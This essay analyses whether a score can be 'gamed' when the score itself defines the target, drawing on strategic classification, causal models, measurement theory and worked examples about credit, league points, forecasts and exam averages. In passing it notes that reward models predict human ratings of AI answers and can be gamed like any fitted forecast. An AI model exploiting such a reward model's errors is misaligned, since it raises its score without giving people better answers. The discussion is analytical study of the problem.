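# When a Target Is Defined by Its Own Measure: Whether Gaming Is Still Possible

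## The causal test for gaming and what it assumes about the target

In research on scores and automated decisions, gaming is a change in behaviour that raises a person's score without raising whatever the score stands in for. For example, lenders use a credit score to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and an applicant can raise hers in at least two ways. She can find a better-paid job and pay down her debts, which raises both her score and her chances of repaying. Or she can ask a relative with an old, well-kept credit card to add her to the account as an authorised user, who may spend on the card without owing the bill. This may well raise her score too, but it doesn't change her income, debts or habits.

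The second route exists because of how American credit records treat authorised users, which Avery, Brevoort and Canner describe in a study for the Federal Reserve. Federal rules require credit records to include accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user, and require lenders to consider those accounts. Card companies generally report every authorised user without marking which ones are spouses, so model builders cannot treat a spouse and a stranger differently. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, uses the same manoeuvre to illustrate what the field now calls pure gaming, which changes the decision about a person without changing the underlying outcome.

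The two routes can be told apart because the applicant will either repay or not, and the relative's card has no obvious bearing on which. Some scores have no separate fact like this to predict. A researcher's h-index is the number calculated from how often others cite her papers, not an estimate of some further "true" h-index. If a university sets out to reward the h-index itself, whatever raises the score raises the outcome, so there seems to be no counterpart to the distinction between the better job and the borrowed card. People still talk as if such a score can be gamed. Whether they are right depends on what gaming is, and the most exact account of that comes from strategic classification, a branch of computer science.

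### Strategic classification

The branch takes its name from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with unread ones. The paper models this as a two-player game. Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and may then alter his features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he alters them only if he can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2. Jury does better the more often f, applied to the altered features, agrees with a true classifier h, applied to the original ones.

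Because h applies to Contestant's "original" features, those he had before responding to the rule, nothing he does can make him better qualified, and every response counts as gaming by definition. That seems right for a family who buy books and leave them in the attic, but wrong for a family who read the books they buy.

Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) calls this the robustness perspective and gives the example that someone who opens more credit cards has not become more creditworthy. A student who studies harder to pass an admissions threshold, however, has become a better candidate. This difference affects how one counts a classifier's mistakes. The classical formula compares the decision a person receives after responding to the classifier with the label she had before. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous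 Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the decision with the label she has afterwards, so a response can turn an unqualified applicant into a qualified one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, had already objected to treating all effort as gaming. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. The student can study, which raises both, or cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when some grading scheme could lead the student to spend her effort on studying. Their model takes it as given which kinds of effort the teacher wants. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its observed feature is a sum, z = x + a⁺ + a⁻, of the agent's starting attribute, her improvement effort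 and her gaming effort. The two efforts move z equally, so nobody could tell them apart from z alone, but gaming is easier and only a⁺ changes the attribute.

Neither model explains why a given action belongs on one side or the other. In *The Algorithm Game*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) give an informal answer. They define gaming as a change in behaviour made to affect an algorithm's estimate without changing the "key characteristic" that the algorithm estimates. If a health programme scores people on food purchases and fitness-tracker data, someone who buys carrots but doesn't eat them and straps the tracker to his dog has gamed it, while someone who starts to exercise and eat well has not. Giving "without changing" a precise meaning requires a causal model.

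### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that give each variable's value in terms of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero if it isn't. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The flame determines whether meat on the grill comes out rare, medium or well done. In a diagram of the model, arrows run from knob to gas, gas to flame, and flame to meat. Variables that take their values from outside the model, such as the knob, are called exogenous.

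To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. The effects of an intervention follow only the direction of the arrows. Suppose the knob is on high and someone sets the flame to low by other means. The meat now comes out rare because its equation depends on the flame, but the gas stays on high because its equation doesn't.

The same method can answer counterfactual questions about a particular person, such as whether an applicant would have repaid if her income had been higher or if her name had been on her uncle's credit card. We keep her background factors the same, change that one feature, and recompute everything it affects.

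### Improvement and gaming in Miller, Milli and Hardt

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put people's responses to a decision rule into a model of this kind. A person has features x. The decision-maker cares about a target Y, such as her skill or whether she repays, and relies on a fitted score Ŷ = f(x), the output of a rule built to predict the target. The person can take an action a that shifts her features to x + a, at a cost c(a; x). Her best response is the action that gives her the most score net of cost:

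a* = the action a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x)

The target does not appear in this expression. The person is after the score, and whatever happens to Y happens as a side effect. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule brings about as the average size of that side effect:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

Here E is the average over the population. The first term is the counterfactual value Y would take if each person's features were what her best response makes them, given the features she started with. We can read I(f) like the result of a drug trial, with exposure to the rule as the treatment and Y as the outcome. If I(f) is above zero, the rule incentivises improvement; otherwise, by their definition, it incentivises gaming.

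Their running example is a software company that filters job applicants partly by their open-source contributions, meaning code written for public projects. Applicants find out about the filter and contribute more. Whether this makes them better engineers depends on how contributing and skill are related. If contributing causes skill, because people learn by doing it, the applicants may improve. If skill causes contributing, because good engineers tend to join such projects, the extra contributions don't make the applicants more skilled.

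An example with invented numbers shows how the test separates the two stories. Suppose contributions X and skill Y each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The company's best prediction of skill from contributions is then f(x) = 0.5x. Suppose also that adding an amount a of contributions lowers the applicant's utility by a²/2. She maximises her score gain minus this loss, 0.5a − a²/2, so she adds a = 0.5 and her score rises by 0.25.

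If contributing causes skill, the equation for the target is Y = 0.5X + other factors. Half a unit of extra contributions then raises both the applicant's skill and her score by 0.25, so I(f) = 0.25. If skill causes contributing, the equation is X = 0.5Y + other factors. The applicant's effort overrides this equation by changing X directly, but Y stays the same because it is a cause of X, not an effect. Her score still rises by 0.25, but I(f) = 0.

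She does the same thing in both worlds, for the same reason. The company's records from before the rule would also look the same, since both worlds produce the same correlation. Only the direction of causation differs. Miller and colleagues build their main theorem on this. Suppose someone had a general method for finding rules with I(f) above zero wherever such rules exist. If they also knew which variables have a direct causal link, and if a change in a cause could always raise its effect, they could find the direction of every link by using the method once per link. Observational data alone do not in general reveal those directions, so designing good incentives requires causal knowledge from another source.

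*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) later applies the same test to loans. In its model, income might affect whether an applicant repays, while education might predict repayment only because both depend on social background. Effort that changes the prediction through a feature like education is gaming. However, the features a rule uses are not enough to classify it. Miller and colleagues give a numerical example in which a rule that depends only on an effect of the target still raises the target, because of what people find easiest to change.

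The formal definition of gaming is also broader than the informal one. Miller and colleagues informally describe gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the target. Under their formal definition, any rule with I(f) at or below zero incentivises gaming, including a rule to which nobody responds and one that makes people worse at the job. Because I(f) is an average, it can also be positive when most applicants only polish their résumés, if a few learn a great deal. A second definition, I(f; x), reduces this problem by averaging only over people who start with the same features x. For single actions, the informal sense is more useful. A response games the rule if it raises the fitted score without raising the target.

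Whether someone is gaming a measure is a separate question from whether they are to blame. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling something gaming is often a moral judgment, usually made from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally, for conduct that ranges from parasitic to noble.

### A target that could have stayed put

All of this requires the target to be something other than the score. In the hiring model, Y and Ŷ are separate variables with separate equations. Contributions affect the score through f, which the company wrote, but any effect they have on skill depends on what actually makes people good engineers. Gaming changes the score without changing the target, so it is possible only if the target can stay the same when the score changes.

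The literature mostly leaves this unargued, I suspect—

and reasonably enough—because the usual examples make it obvious. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a quantity that the evaluator cannot observe, or cannot easily measure, with the features standing between it and the decision. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, note that a credit score may serve both as a prediction of repayment and as the basis on which lenders approve loans. They assume that people cannot act on Y directly, only through their features. They also remark that a decision-maker who could observe Y might simply select on it and would need no predictive model. For them that is an aside about an untypical case. For a target that its own measure defines, it is the normal situation. Bambauer and Zarsky come closest to flagging the assumption, in a footnote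 where they admit to pretending, for simplicity, that "a true and objective version of the world exists".

McDonald reports in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that philosophers of causation agree that different variables in a causal model must be distinct, which rules out pairs whose values are tied together by definition, logic or mathematics. A related condition, independent fixability, requires that every variable be able to take each of its values alongside any setting of the others. Skill and score meet this condition because a poor engineer can have a high score. Being a bachelor and being unmarried do not meet it, since no intervention could produce a married bachelor.

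McDonald adds that whether two variables are distinct depends on what the modeller allows to vary. If there is only one train, "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" are not distinct, because the train cannot be on both tracks at once. If the model allows a second train, they are distinct. So when a target has a definition, the modeller has to decide whether to let the definition vary too.

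Gaming tends to leave evidence when the target is independent, meaning that it has a value whether or not anyone measures it. In the model of Góis and colleagues, applicants who put their effort into the wrong features add false positives, because the lender's rule predicts that they will repay and they don't. A lender can count those defaults only because a default is distinct from a score.

Three cases meet this condition to different degrees. Creditworthiness can mean the chance that a borrower will repay, which a lender may misjudge, or only the lender's approval. Citation impact can mean a researcher's influence on other people's work, or only the number a citation formula returns. Rated helpfulness is the rating people give to an AI system's answers. Developers train one model to predict these ratings so that they can train another to get high ones.

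## Three ways a target can depend on its measure

A thermometer in a feverish child's mouth shows 39 degrees because the child is hot. Her temperature would be the same if nobody measured it. The reading is only evidence of that temperature, and if the sensor has drifted, a parent can follow the instructions exactly and still get the wrong number. Repayment and engineering skill, the usual targets in work on gaming, also exist independently of their measures, which can be wrong about them.

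Some targets depend on their measures more closely. A football team has as many points as the league's formula gives it, and a literary prize goes to whichever novel the judges name. In both cases, the measure creates the result by definition. A rumour that a bank is insolvent (owes more than it owns) can help to cause the insolvency, but only by leading depositors to start a run, and the insolvency is a separate event that might not have happened.

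### Points, prizes and bank runs

Suppose a league gives two points for a win and one for a draw. After twenty matches, Rovers have 22 points from ten wins and two draws. United lead with 23 points from seven wins and nine draws. Before either team plays again, the league raises a win to three points and applies the change to matches already played. Rovers now lead with 32 points to United's 30.

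The formula is the defining measure of a team's points. A defining measure is a procedure whose result is, by definition, the value of the target. A constituted target is one whose value is whatever its defining measure returns. Fans who insist that United are still the better side may be right, but they are talking about the team's quality, not its points.

The prize depends on a verdict, which is a judgment by an authorised person or body that settles a target's value. Suppose five judges rank three novels from best to worst. Three judges rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If the prize goes to the novel with the most first places, A wins three to two. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins seven points to six. The judges' opinions are the same under both rules, and there is no fact about which novel has won until the organisers choose a rule.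 There may well be a fact about which novel is best, but the judges can be wrong about that. Similarly, a jury's verdict settles whether a defendant is convicted, but not whether he fired the gun.

Suppose the bank has lent out 100 and owes its depositors 90, so it is solvent by 10. On Monday a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors ask for 60 back. To raise the cash quickly, the bank has to sell loans at 80% of their value, so it sells 75 worth of loans to get 60. It now has 25 in loans and still owes 30, so by Friday the rumour is true. If the central bank had lent it the 60 on Monday afternoon, it would have kept its loans and stayed solvent despite the rumour.

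One way to tell these cases apart, the error test, is to ask whether the result could still be wrong if everyone followed the procedure. A careful parent can get a wrong reading from the thermometer if its sensor has drifted, and a careful journalist can call a solvent bank insolvent. However, if the league applies its formula correctly to the official results, United's total cannot be wrong. Requiring that everyone followed the procedure excludes miscounted ballots and bribed judges.

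The overnight test is whether the target would change at once if the rule changed and nobody behaved differently. League points would change, and so could the winner of the prize. The bank's position would not change. If a newspaper adopted a stricter standard for calling banks insolvent and no depositor reacted, the bank would have the same loans and debts in the morning.

The underlying contrast is between constitutive and causal relations. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) draw it for social categories such as race. They call constitutive relations "synchronous and definitional" and say that causal ones unfold over time. A bank run takes days, so someone can intervene between the rumour and the insolvency. A team's official results determine its points by definition, with no delay in which anyone could intervene.

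### Predictions that change what they predict

In machine learning, the bank's problem belongs to a wider subject called performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Some defeat themselves, as when an app forecasts an empty road and sends so many drivers there that it fills up. Others are self-fulfilling, like the rumour, or a lender's prediction that a borrower will default when it leads the lender to charge an interest rate the borrower can't afford.

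In the standard notation, θ is a model and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people have reacted to that model. The ordinary approach judges every model on the same data. Here the developer has to judge θ by its average error on D(θ), the data that its own release helps to produce. If people ignored the model, D(θ) would be the same for every θ. A constituted target, by contrast, is given by Y = m(x), where m is the defining measure and x is its input. Replacing m with another formula can change Y even if every x stays the same.

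Accurate predictions can't show which of the two relations holds. A developer may retrain a model on the data that its release produced and get the same model back, which researchers call performative stability. A forecaster whose forecasts are self-fulfilling might even be right every time, but the outcome would still be separate from the forecast. One could measure how much the forecast contributed by withholding it from some of the people concerned, but such a trial makes no sense for league points.

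### Is there anything behind the measure?

Football leagues and prizes have rulebooks, but nobody has written down whether a measure of intelligence, social status, or hospital quality defines its target or only estimates it. Scientists have argued about such cases for a century.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. All the known gauges broke down, so he had to work out how to know what pressure he had reached. In 1927 he gave an answer for scientific concepts in general, that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which scientists measure it. On this view, which became known as operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are two concepts. Bridgman thought scientists could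 use one name for both, as a practical convenience, as long as the two methods agree where they overlap.

Psychology already had its own version in 1923, when Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* replied to public alarm at the American army's finding that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. He thought people were alarmed because they read too much into the word "intelligence". "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote, and the army had competent surgeons who scored low. He offered this definition as a starting point, to serve until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people quote it as if it were his whole view.

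Boring began extending his definition in the same article. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on another, and he explained this by a common factor that all the tests draw on, alongside special abilities such as arithmetic. He compared the common factor to power in physics. He also concluded that intelligence can be measured only roughly, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of his definition. If intelligence were the score on a given test, that test would measure it perfectly. Boring could answer that he meant whatever the tests have in common, but then no single test defines intelligence.

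Denny Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003) works out the problems with the strict reading. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as her expected score on the test, roughly the average she would get if she took it many times with her memory wiped each time. If we define intelligence as the true score on an IQ test, then the IQ test measures intelligence by definition. But by the same argument, every possible test is valid for its own true score and for nothing else. If the first two items of a three-item test make up one test and the last two make up another, these tests measure two different attributes, and it no longer makes sense to say that all three items measure one thing. Adaptive testing, which gives people different questions and places everyone on a single scale, makes no sense either.

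Philosophers raised much the same objections to Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the method defines the concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid. Carl Hempel added that science would end up with endlessly many separate concepts of length and temperature. In 1938, Bridgman conceded that his slogan went too far when people took it out of context.

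*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the realist reply that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. The thermometer meets this condition because a hotter child makes it show a higher number. In his thesis, Borsboom draws a consequence for constituted targets: an attribute that helps to cause the measurement outcomes cannot also be something that people construct from those outcomes. He doesn't see why the question of validity should arise where nothing real corresponds to the attribute. On his view, a league table would be neither a good nor a bad instrument for detecting points, because it doesn't detect anything.

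Most specialists in testing instead follow Samuel Messick in treating validity as a judgment about how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of scores. Realists also have a hard claim to prove, because a good statistical fit doesn't show that an attribute exists. Borsboom cites a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, even though this standard model explains answers by a single underlying ability and coin tosses presumably don't reflect one.

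Realism can be right about some measures and nominalism about others. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) describe the two as attitudes towards measured concepts, and "hospital quality" is among their examples. Someone can be a realist about temperature and a nominalist about league points. And someone who uses a score to make decisions can often settle the matter by saying what she wants. An admissions tutor who wants clever students, and uses a test because she has nothing better, has an independent target whether or not the test is any good. If all she wants is an intake with a high average on that test, her target is a constituted one.

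### Indicators that make up the construct

Socioeconomic status is an obvious problem for Borsboom's causal condition. Psychologists usually assume what he calls a reflective model, in which the attribute causes the indicators. For example, someone agrees that she would make a good military leader because she is dominant. With status, causation seems to run in the opposite direction. A pay rise raises someone's status, not the other way round. Sociologists and economists therefore tend to use formative models, in which income, education and neighbourhood jointly make up or cause status.

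"Make up" and "bring about" are different relations, however, and the word "formative" covers both. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, separates them with two equations. Written out for two indicators, they are:

status = γ₁ × income + γ₂ × education + ζ

index = w₁ × income + w₂ × education

The first equation is a causal-indicator model. ζ stands for every influence on status that the researcher didn't list, such as family reputation. Two people with the same income and education can therefore differ in status, and a researcher who uses only the listed indicators can misjudge either of them. The second equation describes a composite, which has no ζ. The weights define the composite, so changing them changes its value. Someone who scores 80 for income and 40 for education has an index of 60 with equal weights,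 and 68 if income counts for 70%.

Status in the first equation is thus an independent target, even though its indicators help produce it, while the index is a constituted target. This difference is easy to miss in a diagram, because the arrows run from the indicators to the construct in both cases.

Kruasom adds that a weighting rule fixes a composite's value without establishing what the composite means. The Social Integration Index is an example. According to *Social connection and cognitive health*, a review of concepts and measures, scales of this kind assume that social integration is an exact sum of their items, with equal weights and no measurement error, and these assumptions often fail in practice. They would hold by definition if social integration were just that sum, so they can fail only if the term means something more, such as having people one can rely on. Most readers will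 take the name in that fuller sense.

### How data scientists choose a target

People who build predictive models usually start with the data they have and then define the target. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff. Being personable is hard to measure and sales figures are easy to monitor, so the employer may define a good employee as one with high predicted sales.

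Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had arrived at their targets in past projects. Each data scientist also worked through a made-up problem, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". Five criteria came up: the data scientists wanted the target to capture the concept they had in mind (validity), but also to be predictable, simple to explain, usable at other sites and within their resources.

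Several of them had strict cut-offs for predictive performance, and one would go ahead only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were more flexible about validity, particularly when little was at stake. Guerdan and colleagues suspect this is because predictive performance is a single number, whereas assessing validity takes judgment and several kinds of evidence.

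When a target fell short, the data scientists sometimes swapped it for another. One of them was trying to predict complications from diabetes. He began with heart disease, but it was hard to predict from the biomarkers in his data, so he switched to a measure of kidney function. This was easier to predict, partly because the kidney biomarkers he fed into the model were closely related to the definition of the outcome. Some of the model's apparent success may therefore have followed from that definition. He accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said he would worry about it more in a clinic.

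Another participant wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students but had no direct record of it, so he compared each student's grades with the grades her test scores predicted. By this definition, a student who fell short had a poor work ethic. But a student with high test scores might get middling grades because she works nights to support her family. The model is right about her if the target is the gap between expected and actual grades, but probably wrong if the target is work ethic. The data scientist seems to have had work ethic in mind, because he treated two other findings as evidence for the model. The students it flagged were more willing to copy homework, and its predictions fitted later dropout and graduation.

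Practitioners show most clearly that they regard a target as independent of its measure when they expect the measure to make mistakes. One interviewee built definitions of animal diseases from veterinary records. He and a vet looked for animals that the current definition had misclassified, revised the definition, and repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds. He was content to stop with about 10% of diseases mislabelled. If a dog had diabetes whenever the definition returned "diabetes", they would have had no mistakes to correct.

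Sometimes nobody can carry out a check of this kind. Passi and Barocas discuss models that use arrests as a stand-in for crime, although arrests are a racially biased record of who commits it. If a model's training and test data share this bias, testing can't reveal when the model is wrong about crime. Its developers are then in much the same position as if arrests were the target. But whether the crimes happened doesn't depend on what anyone can check, and the error test is about whether the result could be wrong, even if nobody could find out.

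### Conventions that leave the facts alone

People chose all of these targets, and they could have chosen others. The French statistician Alain Desrosières thought all quantification depends on such choices, and described it as agreeing first and measuring afterwards. Before anyone can count the unemployed, for example, someone has to decide whether to include a student who would like weekend work.

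Not all measured quantities are constituted by their measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* says that, on a broad reading, realism is compatible with both operationalism and conventionalism. People may choose a method that governs how they use a word, and the word may still refer to something that doesn't depend on them. The same article describes Ernst Mach's view of thermometers. Different liquids expand unevenly relative to one another as they warm, and Mach held that there is no fact about which expands most uniformly with temperature until someone picks a standard. This gives convention a much larger role than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit does, but scientists who have picked a standard still can't choose what the child's temperature is.

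Conventions cause trouble for the overnight test. Suppose a health service counts a readmission whenever a patient returns to any hospital within thirty days of going home. If the service changed this conventional limit to sixty days, the number of readmissions would probably jump overnight without any patient behaving differently, and readmissions would look just as constituted as league points.

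The error test gives a different answer. Suppose a patient goes home, falls ill again on day twelve and enters a hospital in another town that doesn't share its records. Every clerk follows the procedure, but the count is wrong because it leaves her out. The definition refers to a fact outside the record-keeping, whether patients come back, and the records can miss it. Both definitions are conventions, but the league's refers only to a procedure, which includes the formula and the way the league settles the official results that go into it.

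The overnight test must therefore change how we measure while keeping the same account of what is being measured. The health service could switch from hospital records to insurance claims, and the number of patients who came back within thirty days would stay the same even if the reported figure changed. Moving from thirty days to sixty would replace one independent target with another, much as the diabetes researcher did. With league points, changing the formula always changes the target, because the target is nothing more than the formula.

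People's wording rarely shows which kind of definition they have in mind. "Our readmission rate" can mean how many patients came back or the figure the reporting system returns, and a manager may switch between the two in a single meeting. Two people could agree on everything that happened to a hospital's patients and still disagree about whether it gamed its rate, only because they differ on which of the two the hospital had promised to lower.

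## What the causal test says when the score is the target

Suppose the manager settles the matter by saying that she promised only to lower the figure that the reporting system returns. Her target is now a constituted one, and the score she answers for is the same number. Gaming in the causal sense means raising one without the other, which nobody can now do. (For readmissions a lower number is better, but reversing the sign takes care of that.)

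### Why nobody can game the definition itself

In the causal account, a person with features x takes the action a* that gets her the most score net of cost. Let the target be the score by definition, so that Y = f(X) whatever her features are. The argument then has four steps:

1. Doing nothing costs nothing and leaves her with a score of f(x).
2. Her best response is at least as good for her as doing nothing, so f(x + a*) − c(a*; x) ≥ f(x).
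3. Moving the cost to the other side gives f(x + a*) − f(x) ≥ c(a*; x). Costs are never negative, so her score doesn't fall.
4. Her score is her target, so her target also rises by at least c(a*; x). Taking the average over everyone gives I(f) ≥ average cost ≥ 0.

An applicant will spend effort worth 3 points of score only if it raises her score by at least 3 points. Because the score is the target, the target rises by the same amount. The improvement the rule brings about is therefore at least as large as the effort people put into satisfying it, whatever they do. If the target is the number of books in the house, for example, a book left in the attic counts as much as one that is read.

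Only the last step uses the fact that Y and f(X) are the same quantity, and that fact is enough to rule out gaming in the informal sense. Even someone who responds on a whim, or against her own interest, can't raise the score without raising the target. The other steps show that a rule of this kind never lowers the target on average, but this further claim is easier to overturn.

For one thing, people may not respond perfectly. Miller and colleagues' main theorem assumes only that each person gets at least a fraction ε of the best net score available. With ε = 0.5, someone who has a score of 10 and could reach a net score of 12 may let their score fall to 6 and still meet this condition. If enough people do this, I(f) is negative.

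Side effects can have the same result. In the model, any feature that a person doesn't change directly still follows its own causal equation. Suppose a delivery firm defines a courier's performance as her daily deliveries plus her customer rating. She squeezes in one more delivery, expecting to gain a point, but hurrying lowers her rating by two points. Her score, which is also the target, falls by one.

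Competition is a less obvious exception. In a league that gives two points for a win and one for a draw, every match gives out two points, so the average team earns one point per match however hard everyone trains. I(f) is therefore zero, and by the formal definition every such league would incentivise gaming, as would every class rank. This case falls outside the proof only because f takes no input other than a person's own features.

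The score does not diverge from the target in any of these cases. I(f) is zero or negative because people were careless, hurried or competing with each other, and "gaming" is a poor name for that.

### One example with two targets

The example in which Miller and colleagues base a rule only on an effect of the target has three variables, which we can read as an engineer's practice (X), her skill (Y) and her open-source contributions (Z):

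Y = X + other factors

Z = Y + other factors

The company's score is simply Z. The engineer can change her practice by an amount a and her contributions by an amount b, at a cost of

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of change gets harder as it grows, and C₁₂ measures how the two interact. If C₁₂ is negative, making both changes together is easier than making them separately, perhaps because practice makes contributing easier. If it is positive, making both together is harder, perhaps because they take up the same free evenings.

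She maximises b minus this cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives C₁₁a + C₁₂b = 0 and C₁₂a + C₂₂b = 1, so a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. Her skill changes by a, because practice is a cause of skill, but the contributions she adds directly do not change it.

| C₁₁, C₁₂, C₂₂ | Change in skill (Y) | Change in contributions (Z) | Verdict if Y is the target | Verdict if Z is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
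| 1.25, −0.5, 1 | +0.5 | +1.25 | Improvement | Improvement |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | +1 | Gaming | Improvement |
| 1.25, 0.5, 1 | −0.5 | +1.25 | Gaming | Improvement |

In the middle row, C is the identity matrix, and the engineer only adds contributions. She has gamed the company's rule if the company wants skill, but improved by a full unit if it wants contributions. Her action, its cost and the causal model are the same in both cases. The verdict changes because the target has changed from Y to Z.

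The other two rows show how much information is lost when contributions are the target. Both rules score an improvement of exactly 1.25, but one company's applicants become better engineers while the other's become worse because they give up practice to make time for contributing.

The arithmetic requires only that f equal the target at every setting of the features, so it could in principle hold for an independent target as well as for one defined by its measure. Much of the earlier work on strategic classification assumed something close to this, a "qualification function" that takes a person's features and returns her true quality. Miller and colleagues describe this as the strongest possible causal model, because the features alone determine the target, without any element of chance. This is a huge assumption about skill, since it requires any two engineers with the same record to be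 equally good. League points meet the condition by definition, because two teams with the same results have the same points.

A true qualification function doesn't produce the collapse by itself. A company could be right that skill depends only on certain features and still use a rule f that weighs them wrongly. The same can happen with a constituted target.

### Scores that only approximate the definition

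Even when a formula defines the target, decision-makers often can't use it directly, because the inputs aren't in yet, collecting them is expensive, or the "formula" is a panel of people who can't look at every case. They then fit a model to predict what the defining measure would return. For example, developers train reward models to predict human ratings.

Suppose a university defines a student's final average as the mean of her module marks and gives scholarships to students who will finish with at least 70. It has to choose them in March, before the exams, so it predicts each student's average from her marks so far and from how often she logs in to the library website, because in past years students who logged in more did better. Every ten extra logins a week add one mark to the forecast. A student heading for an average of 68 has a forecast of 66. She writes a script that logs her in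 forty more times a week, which raises her forecast to 70 but leaves her on course for 68.

She has gamed the forecast in the full causal sense, although the target is nothing more than the output of a formula. There are two layers here. The defining measure m fixes the final average and can't be wrong about it. The fitted score f is an estimate of m and can be. Write e(x) for the error, f(x) − m(x). Then for any action a:

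rise in f = rise in m + rise in e

The student's whole gain comes from the last term. Her forecast was two marks too low and is now two marks too high.

The gain available in this way is also limited, because if the forecast is never wrong by more than δ marks, e can rise by at most 2δ, and any further gain must come from m. With δ = 2, the student's four marks are the most anyone can gain without raising her actual average, and someone whose forecast goes up by ten must have raised her average by at least six. Nobody puts more effort into a response than it gains her in score (step 3 of the proof), so when δ is small, only responses that take little effort can raise the forecast without raising the average. Here, any response that takes more than four marks' worth of effort must raise the average at least a little.

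But δ has to cover the features that students have after they learn about the rule. The university will have tested its forecast on earlier students, who had no reason to run scripts at night. Four hundred extra logins would add 40 marks, and the university could not have foreseen this from the errors in the old data. Students also don't choose at random from the new possibilities. A student who maximises f is maximising m + e, so she looks for features that make e large, and she may find them before the university does.

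### Rules that change

Revising a rule produces the same two layers without any forecast. Suppose City have ten matches left in a league that gives two points for a win and one for a draw. If they play cautiously, they can expect two wins and eight draws, worth 12 points. If they attack, they can expect five wins, a draw and four defeats, worth 11 points, so they play cautiously. Then the league raises a win to three points for the whole season, including matches already played. City's cautious run is now worth 14 points, and the attacking one would have been worth 16.

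If the old formula defines the target, City's caution raised the target by one point and was an improvement. If the new formula defines it, caution raised the score City were responding to but lowered the target by two points, which meets the causal test for gaming. Formally, this case matches the library logins, with the old formula as f and the new one as m. But the old formula was never an estimate of the new one, and City were only following the rules in force, so it would be unreasonable to accuse them of exploiting the old formula's errors.

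Giving each version its own target, points under the old rule and points under the new, avoids the perverse result. The collapse then holds within each version, and City's caution is an improvement under one rule and a mistake under the other. But no single quantity called "points" then applies to both versions. That seems acceptable for a league, but less so for a university that wants to compare this year's scores with those of ten years ago.

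The case is even more complicated if a team expects the change. If City put the chance of the new rule at p, caution earns 12 + 2p points on average and attack earns 11 + 5p. Once p is above one third, they should attack, even though caution still scores higher under the published formula, because they are responding to a measure that nobody has adopted yet.

The league could also define points as whatever its current formula returns, even if that formula changes. Rovers, who had more wins than United but fewer points, overtook them when the league changed its formula. If the Rovers chairman had brought this about by lobbying, he would have raised his team's points without the team playing a match. By the causal test this would be an improvement, because the target rose. Most people would object. They could say that a modeller should hold the formula fixed when judging a team's conduct, but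 this definition of points doesn't require her to.

### Does a defined target belong in a causal model?

The proof treats Y = f(X) as another structural equation, like the equation describing how the flame depends on the gas. Several philosophers would say that it isn't one, and that a model containing both a team's results and its points is not a causal model.

Causal models are supposed to be modular, so that one can intervene on each variable separately without changing the other mechanisms. Modularity is related to independent fixability, the requirement that came up earlier with the married bachelor. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, expect sets of variables with non-causal links to violate modularity regularly. Results and points certainly violate it, since no intervention could give a team ten wins, two draws and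 40 points under the three-point rule.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, make the same observation about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, ignoring a smaller third component. A standard causal model would let someone set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, which is a contradiction because 120 and 70 add up to 190.

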